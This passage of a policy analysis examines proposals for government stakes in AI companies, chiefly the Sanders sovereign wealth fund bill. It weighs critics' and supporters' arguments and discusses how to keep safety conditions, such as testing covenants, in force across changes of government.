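| Safety duties | None reported | None mentioned | Public safety is one of five goals, with no required tests or audits |
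| Position in December 2026 | In place | Needs legal authority to accept the shares | Must start again in the new Congress |

Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would manage the shares. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission would appoint directors to each company's board, and shareholders could not sue those directors for putting these goals ahead of profit. One commissioner would represent public safety or national security, and another would need experience with AI.

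The bill could weaken an existing safeguard at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect most of the board. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, including the class that gives the trust this power, so the government and the trust could probably block each other's candidates.

Payments to the public might also discourage caution. The bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs. Sanders's office estimates the fund at $7 trillion, enough for more than $1,000 per person a year (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). But the payments could not force the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends unless the commission chose to sell some. OpenAI, which is losing money, would have to pay all its shareholders about $42.6bn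 a year for the fund to receive 5% of the value of its stake. Commissioners who slowed the company down would also be cutting the payments that voters expected.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Democrats won both houses in November and will take over in January 2027, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could then veto it. He has said that he and Sanders are not "that far apart" on the economics, and Vice President JD Vance says Trump supports giving the public a stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. However, supporting a public stake falls far short of supporting a compulsory transfer of half the shares.

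OpenAI's offer may also need legislation. The American Action Forum argues that Congress would have to create the fund and authorise an agency to hold the shares, and Democrats will control Congress from January. Scenarica thinks the administration could instead make a narrower deal with one or two willing companies, as it did with Intel. But the government got its Intel shares in exchange for money that Congress had already approved. OpenAI would be giving its shares away, so officials would need legal authority to accept them.

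### What critics and supporters say

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) set out the objections of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They warn that a regulator might hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of a company the government partly owns, and that officials who buy software might favour that company at the expense of smaller competitors. They also cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's shares without compensation would probably violate the Constitution, even if Congress called it a tax.

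The American Action Forum worries more about interference. Directors with the same official goals would sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill bars the commission from coordinating those companies' competitive behaviour, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. It also expects other directors to change their positions for fear of retaliation.

Both objections could be right about different issues, even though one predicts that the state will go easy on its companies and the other that it will push them around. The golden share in US Steel let the government save a steel plant, and voters could see that it had. Delaying an AI model would bring the government no such credit and would lower the company's share price.

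The state might also use its influence as a shareholder in ways that are bad for safety. Huddleston and DeHaven point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which the government labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its product to meet military demands. Scenarica says the demands concerned certain surveillance and autonomous weapons uses. If the government had held half the votes in Anthropic, it might have been able to force the change as a shareholder.

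Ethan Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that AI companies want the state as an owner because a fund may protect them against regulation and competition. According to Scenarica, Anthropic has declined to discuss giving up shares and has proposed a dividend paid from a tax on the AI sector. The Sanders bill nevertheless lists Anthropic among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. Both accounts would be consistent if Anthropic supported a fund that received tax money and bought no AI shares.

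Sanders's reasons are about control as well as money. He argues that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so a handful of owners should not decide its future alone, and that the public must be able to slow it down. Returns are not among his bill's five goals, so the bill deals better than Scenarica allows with the newsletter's objection that the commission would be a fund manager judged by its returns. The pressure for returns would come instead from households waiting for their payments.

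Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, supports a small state stake with little or no say in how companies are run. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), he argues that AI companies benefit from public computing power, energy and contracts, so citizens should share the gains. He admits that companies may see a 5% stake as cheap political insurance. Chen's *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research group Data & Society, criticises how the Trump administration uses its power over the industry. Chen wants a later government to use that power to help workers rather than give it up.

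### Do conditions outlast the government that set them?

A contract binds the state whichever party is in office, but the state and the company can change it whenever they both agree. A company that finds a safety condition expensive can wait for a government that cares less about it, then renegotiate. Intel's awards became shares less than a year after the Biden administration left office. A change of circumstances can be enough even without a change of government. The Norwegian government that suspended the ethical exclusions had been in office since 2021.

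The Sanders bill includes limits meant to protect its commission from politics. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the courts might not uphold that restriction. But the bill does not stagger the commissioners' five-year terms, so if the first seven took office together, the president and congressional leaders in office five years later could replace them all at once.

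A condition is harder to drop if somebody outside the government also has to agree. Suppose a British fund, GIC and a private investor sign the same testing covenant with a developer, and each must waive it separately. A new British government could then release the company from its promise to Britain, but not from its promises to the other two. Putting the covenant in the company's charter also helps, since removing it would take a shareholder vote. The government should not own enough shares to win that vote by siding with the founders.

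### Which safeguards would help?

Non-voting shares stop politicians from steering a company through its shareholder meetings, but the state still gains financially when the company grows. The state also loses its say in the company's decisions, which was a main reason to own shares. It could still get test results by contract.

A fund independent of ministers separates the people who manage the shares from those who regulate the company. Kalash would put any stake in a ring-fenced public fund with capped or suspended votes, and would let only independent trustees hold board seats. This would be clearly better than leaving the shares with the Commerce Department. But Norway's central bank already managed the country's fund, and that did not stop parliament from suspending the exclusions.

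The fund's other investments also matter. If it owned only AI companies, a general slowdown in AI would hurt everything it held. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would lose little if one developer had to delay a model. Norway feared selling its shares in many of the largest companies at once, which would be a much bigger loss than a delay at one of them.

A separate safety body helps only if its findings have consequences. Under the Norwegian proposal, the ethics council would assess a company, but the bank that manages the money would choose the response. The IFC has a similar arrangement, and its managers have been slow to carry out remedies after its ombudsman finds a breach. An automatic penalty for skipping an AI test would avoid this delay, because nobody at the fund would have to decide whether to act.

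Kalash would go further and give the state no role in safety as a shareholder. He wants independent regulators and courts to enforce general safety laws, with no exemptions for companies that the state partly owns. This avoids the conflict where such laws exist. But American startups and smaller developers face few safety laws, so a public fund that followed his advice would have little to hold them to. The fund could still ask for tests by contract and leave regulators and courts to enforce the law.

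Published terms make it harder for a government to drop a condition quietly. The Sanders bill would require the commission to publish its votes at least quarterly and to publish a yearly report on the positions its directors took. Norway's published exclusions let outsiders see what the suspension had stopped. An AI fund could publish its standard safety clauses and require the company to announce and explain any waiver within, say, ten working days. The test results could stay confidential, but the public would know if the government had excused the company from a test.
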